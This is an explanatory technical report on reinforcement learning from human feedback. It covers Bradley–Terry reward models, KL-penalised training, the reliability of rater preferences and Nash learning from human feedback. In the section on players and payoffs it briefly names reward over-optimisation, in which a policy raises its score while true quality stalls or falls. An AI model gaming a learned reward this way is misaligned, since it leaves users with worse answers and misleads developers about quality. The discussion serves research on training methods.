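# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a game: how reliable human preference scores are

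## How human comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People compare the model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and its predictions are the reward used to train the first. Developers use RLHF mainly on large language models, which at first can only continue a text and have to learn to do what a user asks.

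In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A language model's policy is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and the model replies by sampling one. Training raises the probability of answers that earned a high reward. Each episode consists of one prompt, one complete answer and one reward, which makes the setting simpler than a game of chess or a robot learning to walk.

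A program can compute the reward for a finished chess game or for an arithmetic problem with a known answer. But nobody can write a program that computes how good a letter of condolence is, although most people who read two such letters could say which they would rather receive. RLHF uses comparisons like this to make up for the lack of such a program.

### Origins

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control, but the working recipe is recent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. The team asked for comparisons because people in some domains found them easier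 to give than numerical scores, and they were just as useful for training. A network fitted to these choices then supplied the reward for the more than 99% of the agent's experience that the contractors never saw. The team could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language. They started with a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had labellers choose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. Five thousand such choices were enough to change the model's style. Labellers preferred the tuned model's text to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was a happy tone, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. For the harder task of summarising articles, the team collected up to 60,000 labels and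 kept refitting the reward model while the policy trained.

Three years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. The result was InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements, and they preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

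### The pipeline

Later systems vary the details, but the InstructGPT pipeline is still the reference version. It runs in this order:

1. Contractors write good answers to prompts (about 13,000 prompts in the training set), and ordinary supervised learning fits the language model to them. This gives the starting policy.
2. The model produces several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one reading of the prompt yields many data points.
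3. A copy of the starting policy, with its word-choosing final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, learns to predict the comparisons. This is the reward model, and its output is the preference score.
4. The policy answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy towards higher scores.

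No person takes part in the last step, so the contractors' judgments affect the policy only through the reward model's scores. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the process, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices between answers, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer alone. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A to some prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then assumes that

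P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The difference in scores, r(A) − r(B), is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A to B. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

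The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. Preference scores therefore have no natural zero, and the comparisons alone give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a tax calculation's. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

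Fitting means choosing the network's parameters to make the observed choices most probable. For each comparison, the training loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.05 when the model scores the preferred answer 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores that answer 3 points lower, so confident mistakes change the parameters most. This method assumes that one number per answer can represent what raters prefer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of an online course, lists several ways real preferences break that assumption, including cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

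### Training against the scores

With a reward model in hand, the obvious course is to push the average score as high as it will go. Developers hold back, because the reward model has learned from answers that the starting policy tends to give and is unreliable on text of a very different kind. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the policy in training, the aim is to maximise

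average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt and y an answer drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours answers that π₀ would seldom give. The penalty weight β sets the price of each unit of movement. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues the penalty had a further job: labellers judged only the style of a passage, and the team relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic.

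This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

in which Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by an exponential of its score. An answer that the starting policy would never give stays at zero however high its score, and a smaller β makes every difference in score count for more. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so in practice PPO approaches the solution by trial. Ziegler and colleagues still measured a significant gap from the optimum after two million sampled continuations, which longer training largely closed.

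Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the solution to express an answer's score as β × ln(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), plus a term that cancels in any comparison. The policy's probabilities can therefore replace r in the Bradley–Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to fit the policy to the human comparisons by ordinary supervised training, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

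### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and 75% of raters prefer A. The odds are 3 to 1, so a well-fitted reward model scores A higher than B by ln 3, or about 1.10. If the starting policy gives each answer half the time, the odds of A in the solution above are exp(1.10/β), or 3^(1/β).

| Penalty weight β | Odds of A over B | How often the policy gives A |
|---|---|---|
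| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |

With a KL penalty weight of 1, the policy happens to reproduce the split among the raters. At 0.25, it gives B only about once in 82 replies, although a quarter of the raters prefer B, so a moderate majority preference becomes near-uniform behaviour. Always giving A, instead of giving A and B equally often, raises the average score by half the gap, or 0.55, and the KL divergence of that change is ln 2, or 0.69. At a weight of 1, the penalty of 0.69 exceeds the gain, but at 0.25 the penalty is only 0.17, so the policy moves most of the way towards always giving A.

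This sharpening is useful if the 25% who chose B misread the question, because it removes their mistakes from the model's behaviour. But if they had a different and equally reasonable taste, training has almost erased it. The reward model receives the same comparisons in both cases.

The result also depends on the original policy. If it had given A only 1% of the time, a weight of 0.25 would have raised that to 45%. In practice, weights well below 1 are not unusual. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 for their summarisers, though they first rescaled the scores to a standard spread, so the table's figures do not carry over directly.

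A cruder way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws N answers from the starting policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. In the example, it returns A unless every draw is B, so it returns A 75% of the time for N = 2 and 98.4% for N = 6. A reward model that put A only slightly ahead, after a 51% vote, would produce exactly the same replies, because selection uses only the order of the scores. Each reply requires generating and scoring N answers. The resulting distribution stays fairly close to the original, with a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for ten draws and 3.6 for a hundred.

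### Players and payoffs

So far, this report has treated the raters and the reward model as fixed while the policy changes. This is often inaccurate, and game theory has terms for the alternatives. A player is any party whose choices affect the outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome suits a player. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss, as in chess. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and can anticipate how a follower will respond.

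The connection is as old as the method. Christiano and colleagues noted that their set-up was a special case of a two-player game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, and the human's only permitted move is to state a preference. Such a game is wholly cooperative. Others fit parts of the pipeline better:

- Policy against a fixed judge. The reward model stays as it is while the policy trains, so there is one active player and the game reduces to optimisation. The hazard is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.
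- Answer against answer. Two policies each submit an answer to the same prompt, and the payoff to each is the probability that a rater prefers its answer. The two probabilities sum to 1, which makes the game constant-sum, and it needs no scores, so cyclic preferences do not break it.
- Policy against a retrained judge. Developers gather comparisons on the policy's latest answers and refit the reward model, which changes what the policy should do next. Ziegler and colleagues refitted theirs 19 times in the course of a run. With one side committing and the other responding, a Stackelberg game is a natural description.
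- Raters against one another. The players are people, each choosing what to report, and the payoff to each is how well the finished model suits them. Someone who expects to lose the vote may do better by exaggerating.
- Self-play. The policy meets copies or past versions of itself, and the reward is the result of the contest, as in the programs that mastered Go.

### Human ratings in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others alongside RLHF. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the answer, mostly in mathematics and coding. Rubric rewards come from an AI judge that assesses an answer against explicit criteria and combines the results into one number. Training on one of these rewards is now a standard stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a study of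 an open NVIDIA model. In that study, reinforcement learning on software tasks alone raised the model's score on a hard coding benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%.

NVIDIA's reports show where human preferences now enter training. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the primary stage of reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards across many kinds of task at once. A separate stage for software engineering follows, then RLHF to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. For the successor model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher", a version trained primarily by RLHF for conversation and agreement with human preferences, partly on newly collected preference data.

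The judge in this kind of RLHF is a language model, known as a generative reward model, which reasons about answers before it grades them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the training of another NVIDIA model. The data include HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and part of a set of 140,000 votes by users of the Arena website, where visitors compare chatbots. The judge compares every pair of answers that the policy gives to a prompt. In the alignment teacher's training, by contrast, the judge compares each answer with a fixed one from Google's open model Gemma 4. The choice of opponent is therefore a design decision that affects which of the games above the training more closely resembles.

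DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has gone further with its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the company uses rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has replaced the conventional reward model, which gives a single score, with the policy network itself. The network judges its own answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations.

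Other leading companies publish less about their methods but still use raters. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) states that post-training aims for behaviour in line with a written constitution, and the company also uses crowd workers for "preference selection" and safety testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training material.

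Human ratings therefore now affect the reward less directly. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers, and a reward model fitted only to those rankings supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. In the newer pipelines, a smaller or older set of human choices shapes an AI judge, which then grades far more answers than those people read. A bias they shared can still reach the policy through the judge, which may also add biases that they didn't have.

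## What a preference score measures

When a rater compares two explanations of a tax rule and picks A, people may read A's higher score as a record of that one choice, or as a measure of what the rater would choose on any other day, what most users would choose, or how good the explanation is. These four things can differ. The rater may have been tired and might pick B tomorrow. A rater who consistently prefers A may have unusual taste. Nearly everyone may prefer A because it is clear and friendly, even though it gets the tax rule wrong.

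The data contain only people's choices between responses. Interpreting the score as a stable preference, a widely shared preference or a measure of quality requires further assumptions. Developers can test some of these assumptions only by collecting data that ordinary comparisons leave out.

### Reliability and validity

In psychological testing, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the tester intended. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example of reliability without validity. When developers ask for the more helpful answer, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. A rater who always picks the more informative answer will make the same choices next month, so the choices are reliable, but they aren't valid if the developer wanted to measure how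 well answers comfort people in distress.

Random errors in people's choices are easier to correct than a wrong criterion, because they can average out over many choices. If people judge by the wrong criterion, collecting more choices only measures that criterion more precisely.

### Where the size of a score comes from

Because the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores is the logarithm of the odds, its size depends on how often raters disagree.

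| Share of choices that favour A | Gap between the scores of A and B |
|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | no finite value |

If everyone chooses A over B, widening the gap between their scores always improves the fit, so there is no best value for the gap. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty on large scores. This makes the gap finite, but its size then depends on the strength of the penalty.

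A large gap in scores does not always mean a large difference in quality. Almost every rater would prefer a letter without a spelling mistake to the same letter with one, so the gap would be about 4.60 or more. Two medical explanations could differ far more in how much they help a patient, but if 40% of raters choose the worse one, the gap is only 0.41.

Nor does the gap reveal why raters disagreed. A gap of 1.10 could come from any of these groups:

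- Mild preference. Every rater leans towards A and picks it three times in four.
- Confusion. Half the raters see that A is better, and the other half guess.
- Division. Three-quarters of the raters always prefer A, and a quarter always prefer B.

Asking the same people again would tell the groups apart. If each choice is independent of the last, raters would repeat their earlier choice 62.5% of the time in the group with a mild preference, 75% in the confused group and 100% in the divided one. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the most widely used preference datasets.

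*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, cites a proof that even unlimited pairwise choices cannot identify how preferences are spread across different types of rater. Identifying this requires rankings of at least three answers. For example, half of a polarised population might rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while in a mixed population all six possible orders are equally common. Every pairwise vote is a tie in both populations, but complete rankings would show that nobody in the polarised one puts B at the top. InstructGPT's contractors did produce such rankings, but the training method split them into pairs.

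People often genuinely disagree about which answer is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Among pairs where at least one rater had more than a slight preference, raters favoured opposite answers in 39% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and traced most of them to length, format, taste or ambiguous prompts. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

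The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave well-separated scores to pairs of answers that divided raters, though in theory those scores should be close together. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when each answer had strong supporters. This is partly because developers often reduce the votes on a pair to the majority choice before training, so a three-to-one split is recorded as a plain win. But the problem persisted when the team trained on every individual vote.

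A comparison also doesn't show whether people would accept both answers, or neither. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each answer separately. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. As an example, the team gives the year of Malaysia's independence, for which both 1957 (the independence of Malaya) and 1963 (the formation of Malaysia) are defensible.

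The 79% is weak evidence of cultural division, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and people accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The study is better evidence that choosing a single winner leaves out answers most participants accept. The third answer in each set had the most support on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73.

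### The comparison set

Raters judge an answer against other answers, and the choice of those others affects its score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* for any preferences that the Bradley–Terry formula does not fit exactly. Their proof uses the fact that the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the training data, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular one.

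Suppose raters compare a blunt answer (A), a bland one (B) and a poor one (C). A is the favorite of 60% of raters and the least favorite of the other 40%, while 90% of all raters prefer B to C. A then beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. If the data contain only comparisons of A and B, A scores 0.41 higher than B. If all three pairs appear equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 65% (40% against A and 90% against C). The best fit then scores B 0.15 higher than A. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, but B scores higher than A once C makes up more than a quarter of the answers that developers sample for comparison.

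*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes fitting a Bradley–Terry model as a projection. Training finds the model with the smallest KL divergence from the real comparison probabilities. When no Bradley–Terry model matches those probabilities exactly, the closest one depends on which pairs appear most often in the data.

This matters when developers collect comparisons in rounds. As the policy improves, answers like C disappear from the data, and the ranking of A and B can reverse. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers would have to relearn the reward model completely after each round. A preference model takes two answers and returns the probability that a rater prefers the first. In the ideal case, it avoids this problem because the share of people who prefer A to B doesn't depend on which other answers are in the data. With limited data,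 it will still be more accurate on the kinds of answer that are most common in its training data.

### Unstated criteria

The raters in that example disagreed about bluntness, and the data didn't record who liked it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. They prove that when every pair is equally likely to come up, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each candidate by the average share of voters who prefer it to each rival. That is why the bland answer ranked first, with an average of 65%, although a majority preferred the blunt answer to either alternative.

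Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and find information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, a small nuisance. For the other 20%, the information determines whether they can afford college. If including it reduces the benefit to each high-income user by 1 unit and increases the benefit to each low-income user by 10, the average benefit rises by 1.2 units. But four in five users prefer the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher.

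Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these, however many it has. They also find that the scores do rank answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently. Tiredness or carelessness among raters may come close to meeting this condition, but differences in income do not, because they change the value of one particular kind of answer.

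Mixed criteria have a measurable effect in real data. In half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a spread of possible scores for each answer, and measured how much of the variation in scores the text accounted for. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two together.

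Another test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 25% of the time. Training on harmlessness data alone cut this to 4%, but left the model no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model that predicted a range of scores for each reply, and judged the reply by the low end of that range, preferred the harmful reply 13% of the time and was almost as good as the ordinary model at judging helpfulness.

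Raters can disagree even when they share written criteria. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to score 360 AI replies to mental-health prompts. Their agreement was poor, and worst on suicide and self-harm. The systematic gaps between them reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave weight to cultural background. The average of their scores need not match any of these approaches. Three people are too few to show how common such disagreement is among psychiatrists, but the study shows that professional training and a shared rubric may not be enough to make raters apply the same criterion.

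### Ratings against rankings

Preference scores also depend on how the question is asked. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, direct comparisons of the same answers. An answer with a higher rating should also win the comparison. The two methods gave the same result, either the same winner or a tie, for only 40.6% of the 500 pairs that people judged.

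Most of these conflicts were mild. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% they picked opposite winners. If a tie against a winner counts as half a match, the methods agreed 63% of the time. By the same rule, one rater's comparisons matched the majority of three other raters 62.7% of the time, so changing the question affected the results about as much as changing the rater. The conflicts were concentrated in pairs whose answers were similar in quality.

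Whether people rate answers or compare them can change which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained system improved on the base model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained system by 5.3. When people rated the answers individually, the gains were about 4 points for the comparison-trained system and 5 for the rating-trained one.

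### Whether raters have preferences to report

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that every choice expresses a preference at all. RLHF assumes that raters have preferences about the answers, that the task captures them, and that combining many raters recovers a common signal. Research on disagreement has mostly been about how to combine raters. Their argument concerns what comes before that:

1. People answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people who answered the same survey question months apart gave almost random answers.
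2. People often assemble a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. They choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate.
3. The task itself can distort the response, for example through a confusing scale or a word that raters understand differently.
4. These problems are most common with unfamiliar or value-laden questions, and developers increasingly ask raters about those.
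5. A single rating looks the same whichever of these processes produced it.

They conclude that developers should check whether responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. The four types of response they distinguish need different treatment. The examples in the table are scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same answer on different occasions.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | Proposed treatment |
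|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
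| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political opinion | Use it for training |

The examples come from PRISM, an international dataset of chatbot ratings. The team also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. In both datasets, they looked for pairs of scores that one person had given to the same or very similar material, and they counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 in PluriHarms.

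In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. These proportions apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' judgement of which material could support a preference.

PluriHarms tested sensitivity to wording with three pairs of prompts, each making the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a more technical version. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, but the rater may not have recognised the second request as sabotage.

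Removing the most inconsistent raters also changed the combined result. It reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts and raised the average harm rating. The paper's abstract gives that rise as over 13 points, but in the analysis, 13.2 points is the difference in average rating between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

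Some of the difference may come from the scale. A person who rates nearly everything above 90 will rarely give two ratings 15 points apart, so severe raters will tend to look consistent. The reversed labels show that the result depends on whose ratings developers use. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one and asked the person to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. The page did not show the other answer,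 so the result may reflect poor memory for unfamiliar text as much as the lack of a preference. Some people's justifications still matched the answer they had chosen.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preference data probably measures clear differences in quality well, since people are likely to understand such a task in the same way and have stable views about it. They also accept that an unstable choice can reflect a weak preference. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a measurable leaning toward A, and training on it can be reasonable.

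They reply that this defence works for constructed preferences but not for everything that looks like them. If a person has no view about a greeting, repeated choices cannot reveal a leaning. And if choices vary with the wording or order of the answers, the average depends on which wordings and orders the developer happened to use. They also argue that carelessness does not fully explain the inconsistencies, because these persisted among people who passed attention checks.

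Full checks would be expensive, so they suggest repeating a small share of the items. This would help developers tell whether people have mild preferences or are divided. It would not reveal raters who always take "helpful" to mean "informative". Developers could find those raters only by interviewing raters or comparing how different groups respond.

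## Preference as a game between two answers

Even raters who know exactly what they want can produce comparisons that no set of scores fits. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the raters fall into three groups:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater's preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For example, A can beat B with 65% of the vote, B can beat C with 75%, and C can beat A with 60%. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Munos and colleagues show with a similar example that it also applies to preference data, since a dataset pools the choices of many people.

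A reward model cannot represent such a cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of all three comparisons, B gets the highest score, 0.07 above A and 0.34 above C. The fit ranks answers by their average win rate, which is 55% for B, 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. But these scores imply that B beats A with 52% of the vote and that A beats C with 57%, when the real majorities prefer A to B and C to A. The fitted ranking therefore gets two of the three contests wrong, while the ranking A, B, C would get only one wrong.

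The choice of pairs also affects which answer ranks first here. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that when one of the three comparisons is missing, the other two fit a ranking. The reward model puts A first if the comparison of A and C is missing, B first if A and B is missing, and C first if B and C is missing.

A single number per answer can't represent a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an earlier model, GPM, that gives each answer a short list of numbers. With two numbers, the answers can sit around a circle, each beating the next one clockwise. A preference model that reads both answers together can also represent a cycle. But this model gives only the odds that one answer beats the other, and developers still have to decide what the policy should do with them.

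### The game and its equilibrium

Munos and colleagues treat preference as a game in which two players each choose a policy, π and π′. The first player's payoff is P(π ≻ π′), the preference model's average probability, over prompts and answers, that a rater prefers the first policy's answer. The second player's payoff is 1 − P(π ≻ π′), so the game is constant-sum.

This holds only if the preference model gives consistent odds when the two answers swap places. A judge that favours whichever answer it reads first violates this condition, and *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) warns that several preference models in current use do not guarantee it. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders restores consistency.

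The method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the policy with the best worst case:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all π′, of P(π ≻ π′).

A player who copies the opponent's policy wins exactly half the time, so neither player can force the other below 50%. The policy π* therefore wins at least half the time against every policy. When both players use π*, neither gains by switching policies alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

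In the example, the equilibrium policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. A rival that always gives A wins against this policy 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% + 0.3 × 40% = 50% of the time. A rival that always gives B, or always gives C, also wins 50% of the time. The probability of each answer equals the winning margin between the other two. B beats C by 50 percentage points, so A gets 50%. B has the highest preference score but the lowest probability, because A and C are the most closely matched pair.

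A policy trained on the scores with almost no KL penalty would always give B, and a rival that always gave A would beat it 65% of the time. The trained policy is also sensitive to the mix of raters. If 2% of all raters moved from the second group to the first, A would overtake B in the scores, and the policy would switch from always giving B to always giving A. The equilibrium would shift only from 50, 20 and 30% to 50, 16 and 34%. Munos and colleagues make the same point with a population that is split almost evenly.

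That stability holds only when preferences form a cycle. If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, however narrow the majority. With only two answers, a shift in the vote from 51%–49% to 49%–51% switches the policy from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

### Finding the equilibrium

Suppose developers simply trained each new policy to beat the last one. In the example, the best reply to B is A, the best reply to A is C, and the best reply to C is B, so training would go round for ever. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, damps this motion. It works on a version of the game in which each player also pays the usual KL penalty for leaving the starting policy π₀. With β as the penalty weight and η as the step size, one round runs as follows:

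1. Blend the current policy with the starting policy. An answer's blended probability is proportional to π(y)^(1 − ηβ) × π₀(y)^(ηβ).
2. Work out how often each answer would beat an answer drawn from the blend.
3. Multiply each answer's blended probability by exp(η × its win rate), and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives the next policy.
4. Repeat with a smaller step.

Suppose the policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time. The first round favours B, just as the reward model did, and a step size of 1 raises B from 33.3% to 34.4%. As B becomes more common, A wins more often and starts to gain, and then C gains on A. The first step of each round pulls the policy towards the starting policy, which shrinks these swings until they die out. This pull also shifts the equilibrium, which is about 44% A, 32% B and 24% C with a penalty weight of 0.1.

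In many algorithms for constant-sum games, only the average of the policies converges to the equilibrium, so developers would have to store every past policy and mix them. In Nash-MD the latest policy itself converges, which avoids storing many copies of a large language model. Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds its KL distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), where β is the penalty weight. With the β of 0.008 and the 10,000 steps used in their experiments, the bound is 12.5, which guarantees very little.

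A language model has too many possible answers for the exact calculation, so in the practical version the current policy writes one answer and an opponent writes another. The opponent chooses each word from a blend of the current and starting policies. The reward is the preference model's probability that the policy's answer is preferred, minus one half and minus the KL penalty. A mixing weight sets the blend, from 0, where the policy plays against itself, to 1, where it plays against the fixed starting model.

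### Self-play that still depends on ratings

Pásztor and colleagues list nine later algorithms that are designed to find the same equilibrium or an approximation to it. Two of them, SPO and SPPO, are both short for Self-Play Preference Optimization. SPO draws several answers from the current policy and sets each one's reward to the share of the others it beats. SPPO estimates each answer's win rate against the current policy, then fits a new policy in which an answer's log-probability rises in proportion to how far its win rate exceeds 50%.

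Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) learns from pairs of the policy's own answers, one preferred and one rejected, without estimating a win rate for every answer. It keeps the new policy close to both the previous policy and the starting one. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on a large set of human choices between images and reported better results than earlier preference-based methods.

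The "self-play" in these names refers only to the opponent, which is a copy or a recent version of the policy. A rater, or a model trained to imitate raters, still picks the winning answer, whereas in Go the rules determine the winner. If that judgment is wrong, playing more matches will not correct it.

### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons, and trained every policy from the same starting model. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match.

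| Policy | Wins against starting model | Wins against RLHF | Wins against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | 99.0% | – | 51.1% |
| Self-play (mixing weight 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
| Nash-MD (mixing weight 0.125) | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| Training against the starting model (mixing weight 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The best of six Nash-MD policies clearly beat RLHF, though no people judged the summaries. The other five won between 28% and 56% of their matches against RLHF, and those with higher mixing weights did worst. Munos and colleagues do not claim that their method is superior, because the two approaches relied on different learned models to judge summaries and a full comparison would need larger experiments.

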